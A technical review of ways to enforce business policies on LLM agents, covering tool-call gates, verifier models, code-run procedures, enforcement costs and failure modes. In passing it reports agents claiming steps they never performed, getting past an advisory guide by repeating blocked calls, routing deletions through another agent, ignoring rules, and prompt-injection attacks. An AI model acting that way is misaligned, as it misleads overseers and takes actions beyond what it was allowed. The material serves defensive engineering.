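| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate was almost always wrong, even though it was deterministic and written from the policy. It would have repeated the same mistake for every customer in the same position. The main test included this gate, so the 12-point gain came despite a gate that mostly blocked legitimate changes.

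The cancellation gate has the best record. All 161 of its blocks were correct, but by the rule of three its error rate could still be nearly 2%, and many of the blocks came from repeated runs of the same tasks. The researchers conclude that this gate produced almost all of the improvement, but their follow-up only modestly supports that claim. Removing the cancellation gate from the set of five lowered success by two points, while removing any one of the others raised it by three to six, and changes of that size may be due to chance.

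The figure for the read-before-write gate has to be interpreted differently, because the audit checked whether the change was right, while the gate checks whether the agent has read the record. Of the 90 calls the gate blocked, 20 would have made the right change and 70 the wrong one. If the policy requires the agent to read the record first, the gate was correct to block those 20 as well, and the agent could read the record and try again. An agent that hadn't read the record was usually about to make a mistake, which is a good argument for enforcing this kind of read.

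Precision also leaves out the violations that a gate misses. Recall is the share of violations it catches, and a gate that blocks only the most obvious cases can have perfect precision but poor recall. Some mistakes don't break any rule. *Think Before You Act* examined 101 incorrect changes that agents had proposed during development, and 42 of them failed none of the questions derived from the policy. If a customer asks for a morning flight and the agent books an evening one, the booking may comply with every airline rule.

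A gate that checks only a call's arguments can't catch such a mistake, because the evidence is in the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) therefore uses a model judge that reads the dialogue and the policy before each decision. On the airline tasks, it raised the share of tasks solved in all four attempts by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It caught more violations than gates that checked only the arguments and blocked about half as many calls, though it can still be wrong, like any model judge.

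### The effect of a second chance

A rejection prevents one call, but it also gives the agent another attempt, usually with a hint. Either effect could explain why agents do better with gates. To separate the two, *Think Before You Act* used a placebo that rejected every change once, whether or not anything was wrong with it.

Their full system combined coded checks with questions to the second model. In a single run of the 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1, it gave these results:

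| Design | Success |
|---|---|
| No checks | 50% |
| Placebo | 50% |
| Second model only | 57% |
| Coded checks only | 68% |
| Coded checks and second model | 72% |

For GPT-4.1, the content of the check seems to matter, and the coded part contributed most. The difference between 68% and 72% is two tasks, too few to tell whether the second model added anything to the code. A larger comparison supported the main result. The placebo raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 26% to 28%, and the full system raised it to 40%.

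With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, the placebo and the real system both raised the same measure from 32% to 42%. This model apparently benefited from any prompt to reconsider. The other gate studies had no placebo, so some of their gains may have the same cause.

The message that comes with a rejection may matter too. Reddy and colleagues didn't test rejections without an explanation, so they can't tell how much the explanation contributed to the recovery. In the drug-label system, the message worked where the earlier instruction had failed, perhaps because it arrived just when the agent needed it.

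Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a stronger prompt would have achieved the same improvement. They argue that prompting couldn't have helped with customers who lie. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the cancellation gate, and in at most one of 16 without it. But the prompt could have told the agent to take dates only from the booking record. The agent might not have followed that instruction either, but nobody tested it. In the Strands Agents result, a detailed procedure did almost as well as gates, which is a reason to try a better prompt first in any comparison.

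### What the gate guarantees

A deterministic gate guarantees that a call it rejects doesn't run. Unlike the success rates above, this guarantee doesn't depend on the model or the number of test runs. According to Palumbo and colleagues, it does require that every relevant action pass through the gate before taking effect and that the gate receive accurate facts.

Their test against prompt injection did not meet the first condition, because FORGE checked the agent's tool calls but not its final reply to the user. A few attacks still succeeded. After the researchers discounted blocked calls, all the remaining successful attacks worked through the reply.

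Some systems described as gates don't guarantee that every action is checked. The gate in *Think Before You Act* rejects a change at most twice, then lets the next attempt through unchecked so the agent can't get stuck. The gates from Reddy and colleagues let a call proceed if the gate crashes. Both choices may be sensible for a benchmark, but a company that needs to prevent every unchecked refund would have to change them.

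### Why success can rise or fall

Reddy and colleagues estimate the overall effect of a gate by multiplying how often it fires by how much it helps when it does. Separating correct blocks from false ones shows why the result can be negative. If the gate blocks at most one call per run, then

change in success = f × [q × (a − b) + (1 − q) × (c − d)]

Here f is the share of runs with a block, and q is the gate's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct. After a correct block, the agent succeeds with probability a; it would have succeeded with probability b if the violation had gone ahead. When the block is a mistake, the agent succeeds with probability c, and would have succeeded with probability d without the block.

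On the airline tasks, b is close to zero because an unauthorised change leaves the database wrong, so the run counts as a failure. Correctly blocking such a change can therefore only help, but a false block usually hurts because it interrupts a run that was going well.

Suppose, for illustration, that a gate blocks an action in 30% of runs. When the block is correct, the run would otherwise have failed, and the agent now succeeds half the time. When the block is false, the agent succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 80% without the gate. If 90% of blocks are correct, the gate raises overall success by about 12 percentage points. If only 30% are correct, it lowers success by about four points. The gate breaks even when about 44% of blocks are correct. A developer can estimate the real numbers from logs and a few test runs.

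The agent's ability to recover from a rejection matters as much as the gate's precision. In one airline task, the gate prevented the violation every time, but gpt-4o-mini kept running into the same rejection instead of looking for a permitted solution, and it failed all five attempts. With gpt-5.2, success fell on three tasks where the gates had fired, so gates that suit one model may need adjusting for another.

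The result also depends on how a company defines success. A benchmark that fails every run with an unauthorised refund gives the gate credit for blocking the refund. If the company instead counts how many customers got what they asked for, b is close to one, and correctly blocking the refund lowers the score.

Strict rules can cost a great deal even when they work as intended. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The agent, GPT-4o, also had a prompt-based defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of results:

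| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| With a gate that checks each action's origin and target | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| With a gate that blocks consequential actions after any untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The stricter gate is easier to state, but an agent that handles email or web pages reads untrusted text in almost every job. Under that gate, the agent couldn't pay a supplier's invoice after reading it. The other gate would allow the payment if the user had asked for it and the account details came from an acceptable source. It let through slightly more attacks than the stricter one, but the agent completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks.

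## When a task has many ordered steps, should code run the procedure?

A gate works well when one action matters most and everything it depends on is already on record. Longer procedures are harder to protect because most of their steps are questions, diagnoses and instructions that must come in a certain order. In a 2026 test on telecom support, agents did best when software tracked their place in the procedure and gave them the next step. Code can also run the whole procedure and call the model only for single decisions. This guarantees the order but works badly when customers don't follow the script.

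### When a gate comes too late

Suppose a customer of the telecom company in τ²-bench has an overdue bill. The policy gives the agent six steps:

1. Check that the bill is overdue.
2. Check the amount due.
3. Send the customer a payment request.
4. Tell the customer to look at their payment requests.
5. Take the payment once the customer accepts.
6. Check that the bill now counts as paid before telling the customer so.

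A gate on the payment tool can require evidence of the earlier steps, but it can't enforce the sixth step, which comes after the payment.

Technical support is even harder because repairs often happen on the customer's phone, where a gate can't block them. If the agent has the customer reset the network settings before checking for airplane mode, it has broken the manual's order, and no later gate can undo the reset.

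Kang and colleagues manually counted the requirements in the benchmark's policies that depend on the outcome of an earlier step. These made up 54% of the requirements for telecom, but only 5% for airline and 4% for retail. An airline or retail agent can usually meet the conditions for a change in any order, so a gate on the change can check most of them.

In their audit of telecom runs, adding a gate didn't fix the problem of missed or misordered steps. With PolicyGuard, the model judge that checks each proposed change, the agent reached the right result in 88 of 160 runs, up from 79. But the number of runs that also had every required step in order fell from 28 to 21, though that drop may be due to chance.

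### Where a check has to run

In the same paper's theorem, a conversation is compliant so far if it can still reach an end that the policy allows. A first deviation is the agent's first action after which no such end is possible. The theorem assumes an ideal checker, which always judges correctly and can stop any action it rejects. With such a checker, the agent follows the procedure in every possible conversation if and only if the checker runs before every action that could be a first deviation.

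The proof has two cases. If the checker runs at all of those points, it stops each deviation before it happens, so the conversation stays compliant. If it misses one, some conversation can reach that point, and the agent can deviate there. No later check can repair the deviation, because a deviation is an action after which the agent can no longer reach an allowed end.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and no real checker is ideal. Developers can still use it to audit a design by asking at each step what the agent could do wrong and whether a check runs first.

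### Keeping the agent's place

Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide system checks the conversation before the agent answers each customer message and when the agent tries to make an unauthorised change.

The preparation happens once per company. GPT 5.4 turned each written policy and list of tools into a graph of 104 to 158 nodes. Most nodes are steps, such as asking for a customer's ID or looking up a bill, and each has a condition that determines when the step is done. Software tested the graphs for errors such as unreachable steps. The researchers then compared them with the policies by hand, but didn't edit the graphs.

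During a conversation, the system goes through the same cycle each time the customer writes:

1. The harness calls a second model, the verifier, with the policy, the graph, the conversation and a saved record of where each request stands.
2. The verifier works out which requests are open. It adds new ones and drops any that the customer has abandoned.
3. For each open request, it starts from the saved position and moves forward through every step that is done. It accepts a fact only if a tool result confirms it, but it takes the customer's word for their own choices and consent.
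4. It stops at the first unfinished step and writes an instruction for it.
5. Ordinary code saves the new positions and puts the instruction into the agent's context.

For example, a customer asks for a particular flight, and the agent is ready to book it immediately. The verifier detects that the agent hasn't identified the customer and instructs it to ask for a user ID. On later turns, the verifier directs the agent to look up the profile, collect the trip details, search for flights and get the customer's confirmation. It authorises the booking only after these steps are complete.

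With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the average share of tasks solved in all four attempts (pass^4) rose from 42% to 62% across the three domains. Telecom accounted for about 70% of that gain, rising from 19% to 61%. Airline rose from 46% to 62%, and retail from 60% to 61%, which could easily be chance. Telecom's policy also has by far the most ordered steps, which fits its larger gain.

#### Graph or verifier?

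The researchers also tested parts of the system separately on 40 of the telecom tasks, with four runs of each. The agent had the written policy in its prompt throughout:

| Set-up | Tasks solved in all four attempts | Runs with the right result | Runs with the right result and every step in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 25.0% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| Gate on record changes | 32.5% | 55.0% | 13.1% |
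| Graph in the agent's prompt | 32.5% | 48.8% | 39.4% |
| Verifier without the graph | 35.0% | 65.0% | 42.5% |
| Verifier with the graph | 67.5% | 88.8% | 56.3% |

An agent with the graph of the whole procedure in its prompt had to track for itself which step it was on. When it reached the right result, it had taken every step in order 81% of the time, compared with 35% for the unguided agent. But it didn't reach the right result any more often.

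Combining the graph and the verifier mainly helped agents finish permitted changes. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the agent had to complete such a change. It solved 13 of these in all four attempts when it had both, but only one each with no guidance, with the graph alone and with the verifier alone. On the other 21 tasks, where the agent had to avoid a forbidden change, the number solved in all four attempts rose from nine without guidance to 14 with both.

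Putting the graph in the prompt lowered the pass^4 score on 40 retail tasks from 57.5% to 35.0%. Kang and colleagues don't explain the drop. The graph had more than a hundred nodes, so it may have given the agent much more to keep track of in a domain where order rarely matters. Developers who already have a flowchart may not get better results by pasting it into the prompt.

The full system scored 72.5% on those 40 retail tasks, but that probably overstates its benefit, because on all 114 retail tasks it solved only two more than the unguided agent. The telecom result is also limited to one agent model, which did poorly there without help, and one simulated customer. On the airline tasks, the same graph raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48% to 68%, compared with 60% for the gate. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72% to 78%, no more than the gate did. The verifier also costs money and delays each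 reply.

### When the agent ignores the guide

The tested version is only advisory. If the agent tries to change a record before the graph authorises it, the harness removes the call and reruns the verifier to get a correction. It then lets further changes through until the customer's next message, so the agent can act on the correction without another interruption.

An agent that repeats the call can therefore get past the guide. The researchers confirmed this at 13 saved points in airline conversations, where a test program stood in for the agent and repeated the unauthorised change. The harness stopped the first call every time and let through every repeat. It also let through a switch to a different unauthorised change.

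The test doesn't show how often a real agent would do this. In the adversarial airline tasks, where customers lied about what they were entitled to, the agent made the forbidden change in 8.7% of trials with PolicyGuide, compared with 12.5% with the gate and 20% with neither. For an action as serious as a refund, a company could keep PolicyGuide and add a deterministic gate that blocks any unchecked refund.

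The verifier also makes mistakes. In the telecom test, 18 of the 160 runs with the full system ended in the wrong result. In ten of them, the verifier told the agent to transfer the customer to a human although the policy offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent said a transfer was necessary but didn't make it before the next check. These eight failures are the kind the theorem describes, because they happened between two checks.

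### Letting code run the procedure

A developer can move the procedure into code so that the agent doesn't lose its place. The code then calls the model only for steps that need language or judgement.

Qi and colleagues argue that code should run the procedure, using the example of a program that has to summarise eight web pages and write a report. A model running the job might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, whereas a three-line loop visits each page once. The model still writes every summary, but the code controls what happens next.

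They also point out that running the procedure in code keeps the context small on long tasks. A model that runs the procedure itself needs the conversation history to work out which step it has reached. If code runs it instead, each call can receive only what that step needs, plus short summaries of finished work. The harness then has less reason to compact the context, which can lose instructions.

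The paper's evidence comes from its own agent, which operates a computer through the screen. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent completed 93.5% of web-browser tasks, 80.0% of tasks across several programs and 100% of operating-system tasks on OSWorld, a standard benchmark. The same model scored 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7% on the public leaderboard. The paper's overall scores, 86.8% against 80.4% for the best competitor, are less reliable because no single weighting of the three areas produces both numbers. The leaderboard runs also used a different set-up, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of moving control into code.

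#### The same rules in a prompt and in code

A better test would give both kinds of agent the same rules. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on travel planning, using a system built at Alibaba. To prevent repeats, the system's code keeps a list of the restaurants already in the plan and removes them from the model's options, whereas a prompted agent has to keep track of them itself.

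The code-run system produced plans that met every requirement 35.6% of the time, compared with 18.0% for ATLAS, a Google system whose agents receive the rules as text. The researchers then put all the rules from their code into the prompts of three other systems, including ATLAS. On 100 tasks, the best of these scored 24.5 and the code-run system scored 37.2, so adding the rules to the prompts didn't close the gap.

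The reported numbers are inconsistent. The paper defines that score as the average share of rules met, but its main results imply that the code-run system should then score about 71. The paper also describes averaging three runs of 1,000 tasks, which can't produce a 35.56% pass rate. That rate equals 64 out of 180, and 180 is the size of the benchmark's validation set. The systems may not have been tested on the same questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

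The code also gave no advantage on travellers' explicit requirements, such as a budget. It met all of these in 38.9% of plans, compared with 42.0% for ATLAS. The researchers say their program focused on the unstated rules and would need more checks to close this gap.

Two systems that Alibaba runs in production offer more practical evidence. One diagnoses servers that run out of memory by taking a snapshot of the memory. The snapshot briefly freezes the server, so the code blocks it until the server has stopped handling customers. Snapshots on busy servers fell from about six a quarter to none.

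The other system investigates app crashes, and its code stops when it can't find a change that might have caused the crash. The share of false reports fell from about 30% to 8%. When the researchers removed checks of this kind in controlled runs, the model invented causes. Code that runs the steps in order also needs an instruction to stop when a step returns nothing useful. Otherwise, it will pass the empty result to the model.

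Writing a procedure as code can also expose problems in the policy. Qiu and colleagues report that more than 90% of 53 workflows passed a basic test within five rounds of work between a person and an AI assistant. Some of the others contained contradictory business rules, which the people responsible had to resolve first. If those rules had been in a prompt, the model would have had to choose between them each time.

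### When the customer leaves the script

Customers change their minds, skip ahead and ask unrelated questions. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who interrupts a hospital booking to ask about a medical condition. In a fixed graph, the developer has to add a path from each step to the question and another back. With ten steps, one kind of interruption takes twenty extra connections. If the developer leaves them out, the agent gets stuck, like the Strands library agent whose fixed graph failed 98% of simple information requests.

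FlowAgent is designed to keep steps in the required order without fixing every path. The developer describes the procedure in a mix of ordinary language and code, and lists which steps each step depends on. In the hospital example, the agent must check that the hospital exists before checking the department, and must check the department before looking for appointments. The agent can answer an unrelated question at any point because doing so doesn't depend on any other step.

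The model chooses the next step, but first the code shows it which steps aren't available yet. If the model picks one of those anyway, the code rejects the choice and returns the reason.

The supervision also covers some replies. The model can tell the patient how the booking went only after making it. If a patient writes "Just tell me the result of the appointment", the code stops the model from announcing a booking that doesn't exist. A gate on the booking tool wouldn't prevent this, since the model never called the tool.

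Shi and colleagues tested FlowAgent with simulated users who switched requests, jumped around in the procedure or avoided the agent's questions. On six of their own workflows with GPT-4o, FlowAgent succeeded in 32% of these conversations, and the best prompted agent succeeded in 18%. In ordinary conversations the rates were 68% and 63%. FlowAgent's success rate therefore fell by more than half, though the paper calls the decline slight. The test didn't include an agent with a fixed graph, so it can't show how much flexibility the design recovers.

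On the researchers' own workflows, FlowAgent's advance guidance seemed to matter more than its rejections. Removing the rejections lowered success from 57% to 56%, while removing both the rejections and the guidance lowered it to 44%. These rates come from a separate run and are higher than the 32% above. On one public dataset, though, removing only the rejections lowered success from 17% to 8%.

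FlowAgent did less well in the comparison by Kang and colleagues, who translated their telecom graph into FlowAgent's format. It solved 35% of the 40 tasks in all four attempts, about half as many as PolicyGuide. The controls they used checked the order of tool calls and blocked duplicates. These checks probably miss much of a telecom procedure, because many of the steps are instructions to the customer.

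### Scripting only some of the steps

In a hybrid design, code enforces the required steps and the model handles the rest. For example, Qi and colleagues suggest that code can run an open-ended search for security problems as a loop with a maximum number of steps, while the model decides what to examine at each step.

The business software company Salesforce has rebuilt its agent platform, Agentforce, along these lines. In the earlier version, the model chose every action as it went. According to a Salesforce architecture guide, identical requests could take different routes, and agents sometimes returned to steps the customer had already finished. One of the engineers who built the replacement, ben Izzy, writes in *Agentforce's Agent Script* that early agents relied heavily on prompts of the form "do X, then Y, then Z", which became hard to trust for critical operations.

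That replacement is a language called Agent Script, which mixes coded steps with instructions to the model. In the October 2025 announcement, *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script*, Winkelmeyer (2025) named refunds and loan applications as tasks that need strict, predictable steps. The new platform became generally available in February 2026.

News reports have presented the change as a loss of faith in language models. The Decoder quotes a Salesforce marketing executive as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." Salesforce denies that it is backtracking and, according to Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, calls that account an oversimplification. Agents used by one customer, Vivint, reportedly didn't send satisfaction surveys consistently. According to Windows Report's *Salesforce Moves Away From LLM Use Over Enterprise AI Reliability Concerns*,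 Salesforce solved this with fixed triggers that send the survey automatically. Sending a survey takes no judgement, so using a model for it only adds the risk that the survey won't be sent.

Salesforce's guide explains the new design with a bank transfer. Code checks that the customer has given both accounts and a valid amount, and that the amount is within the transfer limit. The model can't see the transfer tool until those checks succeed. If the amount is too high, the model explains that the customer can send less, split the transfer or contact support.

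The example also shows how a scripted procedure can undermine its own rule. If the limit is meant to control risk, offering to split the payment defeats it, because each part will pass a check applied to one transfer at a time. To prevent this, the code would have to add up the customer's recent transfers.

Developers can put required steps in a block that runs before the model receives any input. Salesforce recommends this for identity and entitlement checks. The block runs again after every tool call and every new message, so a step that should happen only once, such as a payment, needs a further condition to keep it from repeating.

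A second block runs after the model has finished, but Salesforce warns that the platform skips it when the model chooses to show the customer a tool result that a developer has marked as showable. The turn ends immediately, so any required steps in that block don't run. Salesforce advises moving such steps to the start of the next part of the procedure, but they still won't run if the customer leaves before then.

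## What does enforcement cost, and how does it go wrong?

A check written in ordinary code takes milliseconds and costs almost nothing to run. Forcing a model to read a policy costs roughly 2 to 20 cents per conversation in the example below. A second model that follows the whole conversation can add 34 to 56 cents and make the conversation more than five times as long. The added time and expense are easy to measure, but a gate that has crashed and lets every refund through can go unnoticed for months.

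### Code, models and people as checks

*AgentSpec* (2025), which introduced a rule language of the same name, reports how long its coded checks take. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Testing a rule's conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for an agent that ran code and 1.11 milliseconds for a simulated household robot. Their runs lasted 25.4 and 9.8 seconds respectively, so even a hundred checks would have added only about 1% to each run.

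A fast check can still slow an agent down. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) compared run times on airline and retail tasks, using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Runs took 333 seconds on average with no guard and 409 seconds with AgentSpec. The checks take only a few milliseconds, so the agent probably spent most of the extra 76 seconds on new attempts after rejections. Runs took 480 seconds with Agent-C, the paper's own system, and 494 seconds with DynaGuard, which runs a second model and needed a fifth more graphics memory.

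*VIGIL* (2026) enforces the rules in agents' skills, such as a "never overwrite" rule that one agent ignored when it replaced an existing AGENTS.md file. A model first translates the rules into logic. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions hold, then checks the agent's actions. Enforcement added 4.38 seconds per run. The translation accounted for 92.5% of that time and the check took 0.27 seconds, so storing the translation for reuse would remove most of the delay.

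A model judge costs far more because it has to read and write text every time. Kang and colleagues measured this for PolicyGuide, whose verifier tracks the customer's place in a procedure. With GPT 5.4, the verifier ran 7 to 11 times per task and added $0.40 to the cost of each airline task, $0.34 for retail and $0.56 for telecom. The average airline conversation went from 36 seconds to about 210. Across the three domains, each verifier call added roughly 18 to 23 seconds, which a customer in a live chat would notice.

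Caching wouldn't reduce this cost much further, because 86 to 88% of the verifier's input already came from a cache. Each call wrote more than 2,000 tokens about which steps were done and what should come next, and this output made up about 70% of the bill. A judge that only answers yes or no would be cheaper, but it couldn't guide the agent in the same way. The researchers suggest using a smaller verifier or calling it less often, but they didn't test either.

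#### Checking every exchange

Anthropic's safety classifiers illustrate the cost of screening all of a model's traffic. They are separate models that look for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. They can't replace a refund gate because they don't detect a missing entitlement check, but they involve the same trade-off between cost and accuracy.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these classifiers, from 2025, increased computing costs by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic said in 2025 that the increase in refusals on its production traffic wasn't statistically significant.

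Anthropic then tried a classifier that evaluated questions and answers together. It cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computing by 50%. The 2026 version needs less computing because it works in two stages. A small program called a probe uses the model's internal activity to screen every exchange, which takes very little computing, and only suspicious exchanges go to the stronger classifiers. The system adds about 1% to computing, and in a month of use it refused 0.05% of harmless questions.

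A company that uses a closed model through an API usually can't read the model's internal activity, but it can copy the two-stage design by using code to decide the clear cases and sending only the rest to a model judge.

When a step requires human approval, the agent waits until someone answers, so the delay isn't fixed. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and takes one minute per decision, each approval costs 50 cents, about as much as running the verifier for an entire telecom conversation.

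### The price of a forced read

A text that the harness inserts once can cost money many times, because the harness sends the whole context again with every model call. Suppose a refund policy is 5,000 tokens long and a conversation takes 20 calls. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens as of October 2026. Without caching, the policy costs:

20 × 5,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.20

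With prompt caching, Anthropic stores its processing of the text and charges less to reuse it. The first call writes the policy to the cache at $2.50 per million tokens, and the other 19 read it at $0.10 per million:

(5,000 × $2.50 + 19 × 5,000 × $0.10) / 1,000,000 = $0.022

Caching therefore cuts the cost by 89%. On Claude Opus 5.5, where all these prices are twice as high, the same policy costs 40 cents without caching and 4.4 cents with it.

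The saving depends on how quickly the customer replies. The cheapest cache lasts five minutes, so if a customer takes ten minutes to reply, the next call has to write the policy to the cache again. If this happened before every call, the total would be 25 cents, more than with no caching. Anthropic's one-hour cache costs $4 per million tokens to write. In this example it would bring the total to about 3 cents, a reasonable price for a chat with slow replies.

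A forced read can also push a request into a higher price band. Claude Haiku 5.5 normally costs $0.10 per million input tokens, but if a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, the whole prompt costs $0.50 per million. Adding the policy to a 98,000-token prompt would raise the uncached cost of that call from about 1 cent to about 5 cents.

Forcing a tool call adds much less. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic adds 406 tokens of its own instructions to a request that forces a call, compared with 286 when the model can choose whether to make one. The difference costs about a thousandth of a cent per request.

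The next table applies these figures to a company with 100,000 conversations a month. The prices come from different models, and the cost of human approval is based on an assumed one minute per conversation at $30 an hour, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Measure | Added cost per month | Added wait per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Coded gate | Almost nothing | Milliseconds, plus any new attempts |
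| Forced read with caching | $2,200 | No figure available |
| Forced read without caching | $20,000 | No figure available |
| Verifier that tracks the procedure | $34,000 to $56,000 | About 3 minutes in total |
| One human approval | $50,000 | Until someone answers |

### Loading instructions on demand

An agent can also save tokens by loading instructions and tools only when it needs them. Stettler and colleagues, whose company sells a product that works this way, measured the saving on a simple customer lookup with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent received the definitions of all tools with every request. The other saw a short list of roles, chose one and then received that role's tools. The table shows the total tokens each agent used:

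| Tools in the catalogue | Everything loaded | Loaded on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,404 | 7,247 |
| 30 | 7,422 | 7,385 |
| 75 | 17,156 | 7,837 |
| 225 | 51,330 | 9,084 |

Loading on demand starts to reduce total token use at about 30 tools. Below that, the extra steps use more tokens than they save. Above it, each additional tool adds about 230 input tokens for the agent that loads every tool at the start and about nine for the on-demand agent. The on-demand agent was slower at every toolset size, taking 9 to 12 seconds instead of 3 to 6, because it had to choose and load a role before it could look up the customer.

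Each figure comes from a single run without caching. Tool definitions rarely change, so they are well suited to caching. For Sonnet 4.5, a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, so 51,330 tokens read entirely from the cache would cost as much as about 5,100 uncached ones. The on-demand agent would save money with caching too, so the break-even point with caching is unknown, and the figure of 30 tools isn't reliable for developers who already use it.

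Part of the saving may also come from text that the agent never reads. In a second test, the researchers added a policy document of about 3,000 tokens to the support role. The on-demand agent's input rose by only 114 tokens in a one-message conversation and by at most 963 in longer ones, so it probably never opened the document. Putting the same document directly into a specialist agent's prompt added 2,303 input tokens in the one-message conversation. Loading on demand suits reference material, but the system should still force the agent to read any rule it must always see.

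The additional steps also gave the agents more ways to fail. On four ordinary support tasks, agents with every tool available passed 229 of 240 trials, while those that loaded tools on demand passed 198. Two smaller models, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, accounted for nearly all of the gap. The other four models passed 159 of 160 trials with every tool available and 157 when loading on demand. In three trials, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the role's instructions for a prompt injection and told the customer about it.

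### Rules that change in translation

A gate enforces the rule in its code, which may differ from the rule in the policy. *AgentSpec* tested how often this happens by having OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write rules for three kinds of agent.

Some of the rules o1 wrote were too broad. A warning against pouring liquids unsafely became a ban on all pouring, so a household robot couldn't water a plant. Other rules were too narrow. A self-driving car was supposed to stay under 30 km/h in fog or rain, but the coded rule applied only in the fast lane. Rules for protecting sensitive files sometimes covered only the files in the examples given to o1. The model's rules stopped 87% of the dangerous code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios. Newer models would probably do better, but careful researchers have also built bad gates, including the airline baggage gate, where only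 2 of its 42 blocks were correct.

The remedy is for someone who knows the policy to regularly read a sample of the calls the gate rejects and mark any that the policy allows. This would quickly expose the ban on pouring.

Rules that are too narrow are harder to find because they produce no rejections to review, so the reviewer also needs a sample of the calls that the gate allowed. Developers can test both sides of each limit, such as refunds of $500 and $501. Kang and colleagues recommend that policy owners review any workflow a model generates from their policy, because the workflow may contain restrictions that the policy doesn't.

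### Gates that cover only one route

A gate on one tool has no effect on another tool that can do the same thing. In Claude Code, for example, a hook on the file-editing tools doesn't run when the agent changes a file through a shell command. Anthropic suggests a hook that scans for changed files at the end of each turn, or one that watches a particular file, but both can detect the change only after it has happened.

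Splitting work among several agents can create the same kind of gap. In one test by Stettler and colleagues, the support agent had no tool for deleting users, but a coordinating agent could pass requests to an administrator agent that had one. The coordinator passed requests on in 30 of 60 trials, and a destructive action went ahead in three. When the researchers removed the administrator agent from the coordinator's list, no destructive action went ahead in 60 trials.

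Developers can close such gaps by enforcing the rule in the tool itself or in the system behind it. If a support agent can return money as a refund or as an account credit, a gate on the refund tool covers only refunds, while a check in the payment system covers both, along with any tool developers add later. The harness can still run its own check first to give the model a useful explanation before the payment system rejects the request.

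### Gates that break

A gate can crash, lose its network connection or return an answer the harness can't read. The gate fails open if the action then goes ahead, and fails closed if the action stops.

Most Claude Code hooks fail open, meaning the action normally proceeds when the hook itself fails. This happens when the script returns exit code 1 or any other unexpected exit code, unless its output contains a valid verdict. It also happens when a hook relies on a web service that is down or returns an error. According to Anthropic, developers can make a failed hook block the action instead by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`.

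A hook can refuse an action and still fail to stop it, with no error in the transcript. Claude Code ignores a verdict returned as structured text if other text comes first, such as a greeting that the user's shell prints at startup. A script that blocks with exit code 2 avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on structured text.

Research systems often fail open too. If PolicyGuide's verifier has an error, the agent carries on without it, which keeps the conversation going. Kang and colleagues say companies with stricter needs would have to make it fail closed.

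For an action such as a refund, the gate should fail closed, meaning that no refund goes out automatically while the gate is unavailable. Suppose the gate is unavailable 1% of the time and the company pays 1,000 refunds a month. Failing open would let about ten refunds go out unchecked each month, while failing closed would make about ten customers wait for refunds that staff can handle by hand. Developers should test this by switching the gate off in a test system and requesting a refund. They also need an alert for real failures, because a gate that fails open looks the same to customers as one that approves everything.

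### Steps performed in form only

An agent can report a check that it never ran, or do something that only resembles the required step. In one test, Stettler and colleagues gave two multi-agent systems three attempts each to look up a customer, check the customer's entitlement and log the conversation. Neither system completed the task as required. Typically, the agents opened a support ticket or added a note to one instead of logging the conversation. Either would leave some record of the case, so a manager skimming the file might not notice the missing entry.

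A badly designed check can accept such substitutes. Anthropic's guide to hooks includes a prompt hook that uses a model to judge whether the agent has completed all its tasks. If the agent has written that the tests pass, the model may accept that claim without checking it. The guide also has an agent hook that checks the tests itself, which is more reliable. An ordinary script that runs the tests removes the risk of misjudging a plain pass or fail.

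The general remedy is to check the result of a step, not the agent's claim about it. For example, the entitlement system can issue a one-time code for each successful check, tied to the order and the amount. The refund tool then requires a valid code, which the model can't realistically guess. Checking results works less well for steps that consist of judgement, such as considering a customer's complaint fairly, because they leave no result that software can verify. A person has to review a sample of those cases.

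### Approvals that nobody reads

People asked to approve each action stop paying attention when they get too many requests, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. By default at the time, Claude Code asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published later that year, puts the figure at 97%.

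A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the commands, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic therefore compared people with auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether a command may run. According to an article by Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

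Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the classifier, so it has an interest in this result, and an independent team should repeat the test. A full comparison would also count the harmless commands each side blocked. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if the testers were getting tired, and they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

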